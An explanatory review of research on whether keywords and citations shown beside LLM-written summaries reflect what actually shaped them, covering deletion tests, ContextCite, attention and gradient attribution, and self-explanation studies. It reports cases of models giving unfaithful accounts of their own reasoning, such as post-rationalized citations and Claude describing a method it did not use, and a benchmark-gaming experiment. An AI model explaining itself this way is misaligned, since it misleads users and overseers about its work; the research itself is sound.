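# Keywords and Cited Sources as Explanations of AI-Generated Summaries: Faithfulness and Use to Readers

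## What keywords and citations claim about a summary

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, summarise news stories, case files, meeting minutes and entire books. Products that use them often show the summary alongside a short list of keywords, highlighted words in the original text, or numbered links to particular passages. These additions appear to explain what the summary was based on. Researchers call such an explanation a self-explanation if the model itself writes it.

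Consider an invented news report of five sentences:

- S1: The council voted 7 to 2 to close the Elm Street library.
- S2: Its leader said this saves £400,000 a year.
- S3: Opponents brought a petition with 3,000 names.
- S4: An independent audit put the saving at £150,000.
- S5: The library closes in March.

A user asks a model for a one-sentence summary with sources and keywords. The model writes "The council voted to close the Elm Street library [S1], which will save £400,000 a year [S2]" and lists the keywords "voted", "close" and "save". This respectable-looking summary presents a politician's estimate as fact and leaves out an audit that cut the estimate by more than half.

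### How a model writes a summary

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, give the process a compact form. Let C be the supplied text, Q the user's request and r_i the i-th token of the response. Then

r_i ~ p( · | C, Q, r_1, …, r_{i−1})

The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the article, the request and the text so far. The system draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole summary. After "which will save £" in the example summary, S2 makes "400,000" a likely continuation and S4 makes "150,000" a possible one.

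The formula has no step in which the model lists key words or key sentences. Content selection, meaning what to include and what to leave out, happens somewhere in the computation of p, possibly early. A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it had candidate rhyme words active internally before it began the second line.

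Besides the supplied text, a summary's content can come from parametric memory, meaning what a model can state from training without reading it in the documents. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarise 25 famous books in two ways: from the title and author alone, and from the full text with an instruction to ignore prior knowledge. The same two models then judged which summary was more complete. Summaries from the full text did better on average, but for a few books, including *Ulysses*, the summaries from memory mostly did better. *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) reports a starker result for two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Both produced summaries closer to the reference summaries when given only the title and year of a film or book than when given the whole document.

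Famous novels are an extreme case. Training on many reports of council votes could well lead a model to begin its summary with the decision and the money, whatever the article emphasises, even when the council is invented and the model can't have memorised its accounts.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step, in which the system fetches documents that seem relevant and places them in C before the model writes. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the name, describes RAG as a hybrid of parametric memory and a retrieved memory that people can inspect and replace when the world changes. The model can still draw on its parametric memory. A RAG system can list exactly which documents it fetched, but the list doesn't show which of them the model used.

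### Two readings of a keyword

A keyword can label a topic, like the keywords under a journal article's abstract. As topic labels, "voted", "close" and "save" are a mediocre set because "library" is missing, but they are not false.

A keyword can also be presented as a cause of the model's output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a kind of self-explanation called token importance, in which the model highlights the input words that significantly influenced its decision. In the paper's example, a model classes the film review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative and highlights "boring" as the word that mattered. This is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the verdict would probably have been different without "boring".

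For a summary, even the prediction is hard to define. Without "voted" in S1, the model might write "The council decided to close the library". Whether that counts as a different summary depends on whether one compares wording or content.

Early summarisation programs scored sentences by statistics such as word frequency and copied out the best ones, as Fu and colleagues recount. A list of the most heavily weighted words therefore showed how the program chose sentences, and nearly the same words would label the topic. An LLM has no such list. When asked for keywords, it generates them in the same way as the summary, and a reader cannot tell from the words alone whether they label the topic or identify what shaped the summary.

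### Two readings of a citation

Citations have the same ambiguity. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) noted that two research communities were using the word "attribution" for unrelated things. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports a statement, while a contributive attribution identifies a source that influenced the model to produce it. Worledge and colleagues had training data in mind for the contributive kind. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the text in the prompt and gave an example where the two kinds differ. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a search for support finds nothing, but a search for causes finds the sentence that the model misread.

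Companies have described their citations both as showing where a response came from and as showing what supports it. When Anthropic (2025) launched its citation feature for developers, with document summarisation among the listed uses, it promised references to "the exact sentences and passages it uses to generate responses", which is a claim about origin. In its current documentation, *Citations*, the company promises "the exact passages that support each claim" so that users can verify answers, which is a claim about support. In 2024, a Google help page for NotebookLM, the company's tool for questioning one's own documents, made both claims in one paragraph. It said that the cited text "was used by NotebookLM to build the response" and that seeing it helps the user check accuracy. A later version, Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*, keeps the advice about checking and still assures users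 that chat responses use only data from their sources. This assurance is also about origin, and next-token generation does not by itself ensure that it holds.

The difference matters because readers can test only one of these claims. They can open S1 and see that the council voted to close the library, but reading S1 will not show them whether the model relied on it.

The summary very probably did take the £400,000 figure from S2, since it appears nowhere else in the article. But S2 supports the summary's claim only weakly, because it reports that the leader *said* the closure saves £400,000, while the summary states flatly that it will. The opposite failure also occurs, when a model produces a statement from memory and then attaches whatever passage seems to fit. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. A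 reader may have no way to detect it, because the cited passage can still support the statement.

Under both readings, a citation attaches only to something the summary includes, so it cannot show what the summary leaves out. A reader who follows both links in the example will find both sentences where they should be, but may never reach S4.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and factual consistency

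In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction that later work relies on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because it gives the judge unfounded confidence.

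In the library example, the three keywords are plausible because they are roughly what a hurried human editor would underline. If the model picked S1 and S2 mainly because they come first, as the most important sentences in a news story usually do, the same keywords would be just as plausible but unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful a method is, for which model and task and on which inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation short enough to read is an approximation that loses information, so a critic who keeps looking will always find inputs on which it is wrong. Judging faithfulness by degree seems right for summaries, because three keywords could never account for everything that went into a paragraph.

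The word "faithful" can cause confusion because summarisation researchers have long applied it to the summary itself, meaning that it contains only what the source text supports. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) uses it this way. It found that the models of its day put unsupported material into more than 70 per cent of their single-sentence news summaries, either by distorting the article or by adding things a reader could not infer from it. Some of these additions may be true, but the article does not support them. The usage persists in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026), and Wallat and colleagues note that some authors write "answer faithfulness" when they mean that a cited document supports a statement. "Factual consistency" is a clearer name for the property of the summary, and using it leaves "faithfulness" for explanations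 alone.

The faithfulness of an explanation and the consistency of a summary vary independently. If the model did take the £400,000 figure from S2, the citation is a faithful explanation even though the summary has a consistency problem. A flawless summary can also come with keywords that had no influence on how the model produced it.

### Why a plausible explanation needs no inside knowledge

When a user asks a model why it wrote an output, the model generates the explanation through another run of next-token prediction, as Sarkar (2024) describes in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. The result has the form of a justification, but it isn't based on a record of the weights and activations that produced the output, because the model has no such record. Sarkar argues that asking for the output and the explanation in a single prompt does not help, although it may change the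 output, since the request for an explanation is then part of the prompt the model is answering.

When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, the model ran two computations in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that determined its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it instead described the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own method for doing it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute models' ability to produce explanations that people find convincing to the breadth of human writing in the training data and the use of human feedback. A model that has learned which words people underline in news stories can name "voted", "close" and "save" for the library article without any information about what influenced its summary.

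People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 1970s experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices.

Sarkar's "cannot" is probably too strong if it covers every possible model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict, among other things, whether an answer would change if someone removed a hint from the prompt, which is close to what a causal keyword implies. The models learned to do this, and a model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model did, even when the other was more capable. But the models needed training to do this, and the correct answers for that training came from actually removing the hints.

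Evidence of introspection in models without such training is weaker than it can seem. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a test in which models had to predict how strongly they held to a remembered fact (Paris is the capital of France) when the prompt contradicted it (Rome is). Earlier researchers had taken success as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier that saw only the names involved did as well or better, so the task did not require introspection.

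Self-explanations can still be useful, even if they are only informed guesses. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour better when they could read its explanations, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) conclude that self-explanations are "highly plausible, questionably faithful". The general evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

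We can't settle particular cases by comparing the explanation with the true one, because no true one is available. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation. Asking editors to mark the important words in the library article would show what editors find important, which is a measure of plausibility. Looking inside the model is slow and reveals only part of what it does. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, and its method captured a fraction of the computation.

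Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, most often from deletion tests, which remove part of the input to see what changes. Parametric memory complicates these tests because if the model learned a fact in training, removing the passage that states it may change nothing. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines this masking effect.

An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever its output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, though every highlight misrepresented what the model had done. Conversely, a perfectly faithful citation of S2 could still leave the reader believing in a saving of £400,000.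 Any keyword or citation beside a summary therefore raises two separate questions, whether it matches what shaped the summary and whether it helps a reader judge the summary.

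## Measuring which parts of the input shaped a summary

A tester can check whether S2 shaped the library summary by deleting S2 and seeing whether the summary becomes less likely. *ERASER* (DeYoung et al., 2019) uses this idea to define two measures for text classifiers that highlight the words behind a verdict. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the verdict falls when a tester removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the tester keeps only those words.

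Both measures carry over to summaries if one takes logarithms. For a summary y, an input x and the evidence E that an explanation names:

comprehensiveness = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without E)

sufficiency = log p(y | x) − log p(y | E alone)

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and close to zero on sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the evidence is sufficient.

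The test uses logarithms because the probability of a whole summary is tiny. A classifier chooses among a few labels, so its probabilities are numbers like 0.9, but a 60-token summary has a probability of about one in a billion billion if each token has a probability of 0.5. The difference between two numbers that small means little to a reader. The difference between their logarithms corresponds to the ratio of the two probabilities, which is readable for a summary of any length. The tester gives the model the shortened article and records the probability it assigns to each token of the old summary, without having it write a new one.

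The same formulas work for one sentence or clause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count only the tokens of the chosen statement and leave the earlier part of the response in place. Suppose that the library summary has reached "The council voted to close the Elm Street library", and that the clause about the saving then has these invented log-probabilities:

| Text given to the model | Log-probability of the savings clause | Fall from the full article |
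|---|---|---|
| Full article | −2.0 | |
| Without S2 (the leader's £400,000) | −9.0 | 7.0 |
| Without S4 (the audit's £150,000) | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| S2 alone | −2.5 | 0.5 |

Without S2, the clause is about 1,100 (e^7) times less likely, and S2 alone nearly restores its original probability, so a citation of S2 passes both tests. The negative number for S4 means that the clause with the leader's figure becomes about 1.5 times more likely without the audit, an effect too weak to have changed the summary.

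Suppose the article also had a sixth sentence (S6), "The closure would save £400,000 a year, the leader told reporters." The clause has a log-probability of −1.9 with all six sentences, −2.2 without S2, −2.1 without S6 and −9.0 without either. Leave-one-out deletion, which removes one sentence at a time, gives S2 a score of 0.3 and S6 a score of 0.2. Deleting both lowers the log-probability by 7.1, so it would be wrong to conclude from the small individual scores that neither sentence mattered much. Redundancy like this is common in news writing, where a key number often appears in the opening lines and again in a quotation.

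### When a provider hides the probabilities

These calculations require the probability of a fixed text, which many commercial providers supply but some do not (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025, *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*). *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for this probability by having the model write a new summary from the altered article and scoring how similar it is to the old one. The similarity scores include BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, and the output of a model that judges whether one text implies the other.

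A score for the whole text can mislead, because replacing "£400,000" with "£150,000" changes the claim but leaves most of the sentence the same. It is safer to compare claims, for example by having the model summarise the library article 20 times with S2 and 20 times without it, then counting how many summaries in each set put the saving at £400,000. Repetition matters because the system draws tokens at random, so two summaries of the same article can differ even when nothing has been deleted. This method requires generating many more summaries, and a person or another model has to pick out the claims.

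Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the two approaches on DistilBart, a small summarisation model whose probabilities they could access. They used single-sentence summaries of BBC-style news from the XSum dataset. Of the text-based measures, BERTScore produced rankings closest to those from log-probabilities, but all the text-based rankings clearly differed from the log-probability ones. The researchers recommend using log-probabilities wherever a provider supplies them.

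### ContextCite: random deletions and a sparse linear model

Testing every combination of sentences would solve the redundancy problem, but an article of 30 sentences has about a billion combinations. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests a small random sample instead:

1. Split the article into d sentences.
2. Keep or drop each sentence at random with even odds, and repeat this to produce, say, 32 shortened articles. A list v of ones and zeros records which sentences each version keeps.
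3. Give the model each shortened article and record f(v), the probability that it assigns to the original statement.
4. Convert each probability to a logit, log(f / (1 − f)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, while logits have no limits and suit a linear fit better.
5. Fit the linear model b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to the results, using LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

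The weight w_i is the score of sentence i. It estimates how much keeping that sentence raises the logit of the statement.

The penalty in the last step matters because 32 results would not normally be enough to estimate 100 weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. In summaries and answers by Llama-3-8B, often only a few sentences were relevant, even when the text was long. If only k of d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k log d, so a longer article requires few extra runs. One of their examples needed 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences. The attribution still takes about 32 times as much computation as the original response, although the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in a summary.

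The six-sentence library article shows how a linear model handles redundancy. This simplified version omits the penalty, uses log-probabilities instead of logits, and assumes that only S2 and S6 affect the clause. If the four combinations of S2 and S6 occur equally often, the best linear fit gives S2 a weight of 3.6 and S6 a weight of 3.5.

| Sentences kept | Actual log-probability | Linear model's prediction |
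|---|---|---|
| S2 and S6 | −1.9 | −0.25 |
| S2 only | −2.1 | −3.75 |
| S6 only | −2.2 | −3.85 |
| Neither | −9.0 | −7.35 |

This improves on leave-one-out deletion because both sentences now receive substantial credit. But every prediction is wrong by 1.65, and the predicted drop from deleting S2 alone is 3.6, when the actual drop is 0.3. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear assumption to fail when several sentences carry the same information, as they do here. They suggest leaving a few random deletions out of the fit and checking whether the fitted weights predict their effects.

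Their main evaluation used that kind of check along with comprehensiveness, which they call the top-k log-probability drop. This is how much the output's log-probability falls after the k highest-scoring sentences are deleted. One of the three tasks was summarising CNN/DailyMail news articles in up to three sentences. On Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out deletion, averaged attention, gradients and a search for similar sentences.

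Later methods try to make better use of the deletions. Pan and colleagues choose each combination based on earlier results, so that sentences that look influential appear in more tests. They compared their method, CAMAB, with ContextCite and with SHAP, which averages a sentence's contribution over many combinations of the other sentences. Each method could query Llama-3.1-8B 40 times. The table shows how much log-probability fell on CNN/DailyMail when they deleted the sentences each method ranked highest. They average log-probabilities over tokens, so the numbers are much smaller than those in the library example.

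| Method | Top sentence deleted | Top three deleted | Top five deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMAB | 0.400 | 0.840 | 1.129 |
| SHAP | 0.398 | 0.843 | 1.041 |
| ContextCite | 0.358 | 0.801 | 1.025 |
| Random choice | 0.073 | 0.224 | 0.389 |

All three methods found sentences that mattered far more than random ones, and the methods differed little from one another. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the structure of news stories, which concentrate key information in predictable places. Influence also seems more spread out in summaries than in answers. Deleting five random sentences did about a third as much damage as deleting CAMAB's top five on CNN/DailyMail, but only about a seventh as much on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset with texts of similar length. This is expected, since an answer may depend on two facts while a summary draws on the whole article. A short list of sources therefore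 accounts for less of a summary than of an answer.

For very long documents, even deleting each sentence once takes a lot of computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation partly by running the deletions on a smaller model, but the smaller that model was, the less its scores matched those of the real one. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses leave-one-out deletion, but compares the model's full range of next-token probabilities before and after, not only the probability of the token it generated. This captures more of each deletion's effect without a linear model. Because the method still removes one sentence at a time, it would miss the redundancy in the library article, and it was tested only on question answering.

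ContextCite has also revealed unexpected causes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues were testing planted text meant to stop Phi-3-mini from summarising Wikipedia articles when they found that the model refused to summarise one about Tupper Lake, New York, even without that text. ContextCite traced the refusal to the article's sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. A search for passages that support the output would have missed this cause, because a refusal contains no claim about the article to support.

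Keywords are harder to score than sentences. An article has far more of them, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do, which would make a linear model less accurate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore score sentences first, then divide only the important ones into phrases or words. In one of their examples, this method traced the word "motorway" in a summary to "M54" in the article, a link that a search for matching words would miss. The same deletions can also test keywords that a model generates to explain its own summary.

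### Attention and gradients

Deletion treats the model as a closed box. Anyone who has the model's weights can also look inside it, usually at much lower cost.

A transformer, the type of network behind current LLMs, has many components called attention heads. For each new token, every head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens before it, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each one. A simple attribution method scores each sentence of the article by averaging the weights over all heads and adding them up within the sentence. The model computes the weights anyway, so the scores take little extra computation.

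Attention weights are also unreliable. In the ContextCite experiments, averaged attention came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Averaging mixes attention heads that do different jobs, which probably explains much of this. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini listed three field goals from a football report. One head put high weight on the three distances in the report, while two others put high weight on apparently unrelated words.

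Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. They make 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 training examples, then fit one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicts the deletions' effects. Training takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but it is done only once. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run. Across four datasets, including CNN/DailyMail, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new ContextCite-style model to each response with many deletions. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did badly. However, AT2 learns from deletions, so it inherits any problems with measuring influence that way.

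Gradient-based methods measure how much the log-probability of the summary would change if the numbers representing a given word changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this for every word, and a sentence's score is the sum of the sizes of the gradients within it. A backward pass takes more time and memory than a forward one but much less than 32 deletions. But a tiny change to a word may not have the same effect as removing it. Averaged over their datasets, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found gradients consistently worse than AT2 at predicting the effects of deletions, and AT2 ran more than eight times as fast as one backward pass.

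Two methods from 2026 are meant to improve on this. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* describes Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention and recomputes the scores at each generated token. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) starts from the model's internal representation of the output token and works back through the layers to the input. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B that masked individual tokens, it did well in both of the very different settings tested, while gradients and several attention-based methods did not. Those experiments did not involve summaries, so they don't show whether it would beat AT2 or ContextCite at explaining them.

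Methods that use a model's internals are unavailable to outsiders studying Claude, GPT or Gemini, because those models' weights are not public. Most of the evidence above comes from open models with 20 billion parameters or fewer.

### A clinical study of support, not influence

The highest scores for attribution in summarisation come from *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Its system, ClinTrace, uses plain averaged attention to match each word of a clinical summary to the source sentence with the most attention. For each summary sentence, it then cites the source sentences matched to enough of the words in that summary sentence. The paper tests it on 1,603 chest X-ray reports and 1,405 text-only conversations between doctors and patients, using summaries from Qwen3-8B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has extra medical training.

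For Qwen3-8B, ClinTrace's citations scored 92.2 out of 100 on the X-ray reports and 88.5 on the conversations. The score, called F1, is highest when the citations include all the right sentences and no others. When asked for its own citations, Qwen3-8B scored 28.5 and 34.1, barely above the 27.3 and 31.0 for random choice. Citations from the medical model's attention scored 97.2 and 94.1, higher than either set for Qwen3-8B.

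Claude Opus 4.6 chose the source sentences that this study counted as correct. It was given the source and one summary sentence, and was asked to name the source sentences that the summary sentence drew on. It had no information about Qwen3-8B's internal computation, so ClinTrace's score measures agreement about which sentences appear to support the summary. Yan and colleagues did not test the effect of deleting source sentences, and they describe attention-based attribution as "correlational, not causal".

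This is consistent with the earlier results, because averaged attention can be very good at finding supporting sentences and still be bad at predicting the effect of deleting sentences. A good causal method might even score lower on Claude's reference answers. If the model recalled a fact from its training, ContextCite would rightly give a low score to the sentence containing that fact, but Claude would still list the sentence as support.

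The poor results for self-citation also deserve some caution, because the competing methods that searched for similar text did little better than chance, even though such searches can work well. In *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025), analysts judged the source sentences that a similarity search had found for news and cybersecurity summaries. When GPT-3.5 had written the summary by paraphrasing extracted sentences, the analysts found full support at least 74 per cent of the time. The search did not use GPT-3.5's probabilities or internals, so it would return the same sources for an identical summary written by another model or a person.

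Yan and colleagues also used the strength of attention to flag doubtful sentences. When they withheld the fifth of the medical model's output with the weakest attention, the share that Claude judged fully supported rose from 61.7 to 72.6 per cent. The gain for Qwen3-8B was slight. But strong attention is not the same as support. In two of their examples, the bare heading "IMPRESSION:" scored about as high as the correct sentence after it.

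Some question-answering results measure support in the same way. Li, Chen and colleagues report that their method was on average about 10.7 per cent more accurate than its competitors at picking the sentence that the dataset labels as the evidence for the answer. The method uses deletions to choose the sentence, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model depended on that sentence.

### What deletion tests get wrong

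Deletion is the best available evidence of influence, but deleting a sentence can also change how the remaining text reads. S2 begins "Its leader said this saves", and without S1 neither "its" nor "this" refers to anything. If deleting S1 makes the savings clause less likely, that may be because S1 mattered or because S2 is hard to interpret without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a worse example, in which deletion changes the meaning: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. Sufficiency is especially vulnerable to these problems because it can leave a single sentence with no context.

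Models may also behave oddly on text with words removed, for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately produced this behavior in classifiers by adding a procedure that detects whether words are missing and adjusts the classifier's confidence accordingly, without changing its predictions on normal inputs. On a dataset of medical trials, the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's accuracy stayed the same. No one suggests that ordinary LLMs contain such a procedure, but the experiment shows that a high score can reflect how a model treats damaged inputs. A developer who trained a model to score well might get this result unintentionally.

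A source can also influence a later sentence of a summary through an earlier one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If a tester deletes the source sentence with the birth year but leaves the first sentence of the response in place, the model can still work out the age. The source then seems irrelevant to "34", although the figure was derived from it. The test could miss influence in the same way when a summary states a decision and then its consequences.

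Another drawback of log-probabilities is that they depend on exact wording. If S2 said "nearly half a million pounds" instead of "£400,000", the clause with the exact figure would become much less likely even if the model's choice of content had not changed. Regenerating summaries and comparing their claims is slower, but it comes closer to measuring content selection.

Different measures also rank explanations differently. *ERASER* tested attention and gradients on seven classification datasets. On five of them, gradients had better comprehensiveness and attention had better sufficiency. Ranking explanations by their agreement with people gives another order. On a set of common-sense questions, LIME, an earlier method related to ContextCite, had about three times the comprehensiveness of random scores, but the random scores matched human highlights slightly better. Monteiro Paes and colleagues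 found a similar disagreement when they showed explanations of news summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company. The participants thought explanations based on BERTScore captured the model's behaviour better than those based on its log-probabilities, an advantage that the automated tests had not shown. They were judging plausibility, since they could not see what the model had relied on.

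Even which of two deletion methods does better can depend on the set-up. In the ContextCite experiments, a version of SHAP did worse than ContextCite at finding influential sentences, but SHAP did better in Pan and colleagues' experiments, possibly because they scored every method by log-probability and ContextCite was the only one of the three that they did not fit to log-probabilities. The amount of deleted text also matters. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that methods differ in how widely they spread their scores, which can affect test results. Comparing three keywords with three whole sentences would have this problem, since deleting the sentences removes far more of the article. A fair test would delete the same number of words in both cases, and also delete randomly chosen words to show how much of the effect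 comes from deletion alone.

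## Whether the words a model names are the ones it relied on

A deletion test works on any list of words, including one the model supplied. Nearly all such tests concern classification, where the output is a single label, so they are indirect evidence about keywords shown beside a summary.

### How to ask for keywords

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT either to score every word in a film review or to list the most significant ones. They tried each format both before and after the model's answer, using 100 reviews. For the scores, they asked for a number from −1 to 1 for each word and punctuation mark. In "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "offers" and "rare", and 0 to everything else. For the list, they asked for the three most significant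 words in a review that began "A film that takes you inside the rhythms of its subject", and ChatGPT named "rhythms", "experience" and "watch".

It matters whether a model lists keywords before or after its answer, because it generates text based on what it has already written. A list written first can influence the answer, but one written afterwards cannot and may only be a justification for it.

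Sarkar noted that asking for an explanation can also change the answer. ChatGPT labelled 92 per cent of the reviews correctly when it wasn't asked for an explanation, 88 per cent when it scored the words after labelling and 85 per cent when it scored them first. With short lists the figures were 83 and 80 per cent. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, as there were only 100 reviews, but asking a model for keywords may slightly change the summary it writes.

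The wording of the request affects what a model's list of words means. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked for the most important words "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". This wording calls for a causal claim that a tester can check. A plain request for "keywords" doesn't call for such a claim, so a model could reasonably answer with topic labels.

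### Equal scores for different words

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's word scores with two deletion methods. Occlusion leaves out one word at a time, and LIME, like ContextCite, fits a linear model to the results of random deletions. The table gives each method's comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better).

| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness, scores first | Sufficiency, scores first | Comprehensiveness, scores after | Sufficiency, scores after |
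|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT itself | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

ChatGPT did about as well as LIME with far less computation. LIME needed an average of 183 altered reviews and about 20 minutes for each explanation, while ChatGPT wrote its scores along with the label.

However, the three methods differed greatly in which words they identified as important. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may be too coarse to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods may be mediocre and a much better explanation may exist. Redundancy could also contribute, since when a reviewer praises a film in four ways, several sets of words would each support the same label.

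There is good evidence that the tests were coarse. ChatGPT's provider did not supply probabilities, so Huang and colleagues used the confidence figure that ChatGPT wrote beside each label, which was usually a round number. Removing a single word left this figure unchanged for 82.6 per cent of words when the scores came first, and for 54.5 per cent when they came after. In one example, confidence for the review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" fell from 0.9 to 0.8 without "ever" and "greatest", and was still 0.8 when only "One of the" and "movies" were left. With a measure this insensitive, good and bad lists would get similar marks. The published comparison also has no row for randomly chosen words, so "as faithful as LIME" could mean that both were good or both were close to chance.

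ChatGPT's scores look more like imitation than measurement. When it gave the scores first, it used fewer than three distinct values for an average review of 18 words. To get finer scores, Huang and colleagues showed ChatGPT worked examples with values such as 0.033 for "the". ChatGPT then gave 0.033 to "the" and a dozen other words in a new review.

A larger comparison did not find the parity reported for ChatGPT three years earlier. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, had three LLMs decide whether two records, such as two product listings, described the same thing. Across ten datasets, the models' own importance scores were often unstable from one prompting style to another and only weakly faithful. Methods that altered the records and measured how the answer changed did significantly better. The task may suit deletion tests,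 because changing "D850" to "D750" in a camera listing can reverse the answer by itself, whereas a film review rarely depends on one word.

Teofili and colleagues deliberately did not tell the models how to work out the scores. When asked afterwards what procedure they had followed, different models gave largely inconsistent answers. The scores still had some use as guesses. A hybrid method, ELLMER, starts by altering the features that a model names. It produced explanations about as good as the full search did, using as little as a tenth of the computation.

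### Redacting the named words in a new session

Madsen and colleagues designed a check that needs neither probabilities nor confidence figures:

1. The model classifies a text. "Unknown" is one of the permitted answers.
2. In a separate session, the model lists the words without which nobody could determine the answer.
3. A program replaces those words in the text with a placeholder that reads REDACTED.
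4. In a new session, the model classifies the redacted text under the same instructions as before. The explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify it.

The last step needs a new session because the earlier conversation would show the model which answer the tester expects. The placeholder keeps the grammar mostly intact, which avoids some of the problems with simply deleting words. Madsen and colleagues counted only texts that the model had initially classified correctly.

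In one example, Llama 2 70B had to decide whether a news item implied that "Microsoft's Hotmail has raised its storage capacity to 250MB". It answered yes and listed "Microsoft", "Hotmail", "storage capacity" and "250MB", along with Hotmail's rivals Google, Yahoo and Lycos. With these words redacted, it answered "unknown", so the list passed the check, even though the rivals are irrelevant to the question. The check penalises a list for leaving out necessary words but not for including unnecessary ones.

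The researchers used four tasks: labelling film reviews, answering simple questions about where someone is, answering questions about short stories, and judging whether one text implies another. They also tried a variant in which the model rewrote the text with the important words already redacted. The table gives the results for both versions.

| Model | Faithfulness of the words it listed or redacted |
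|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Good on implication and location questions, poor on film reviews and stories |
| Llama 2 7B | Very poor at listing words |
| Mistral 7B | Far better than any other model at listing words for film reviews |
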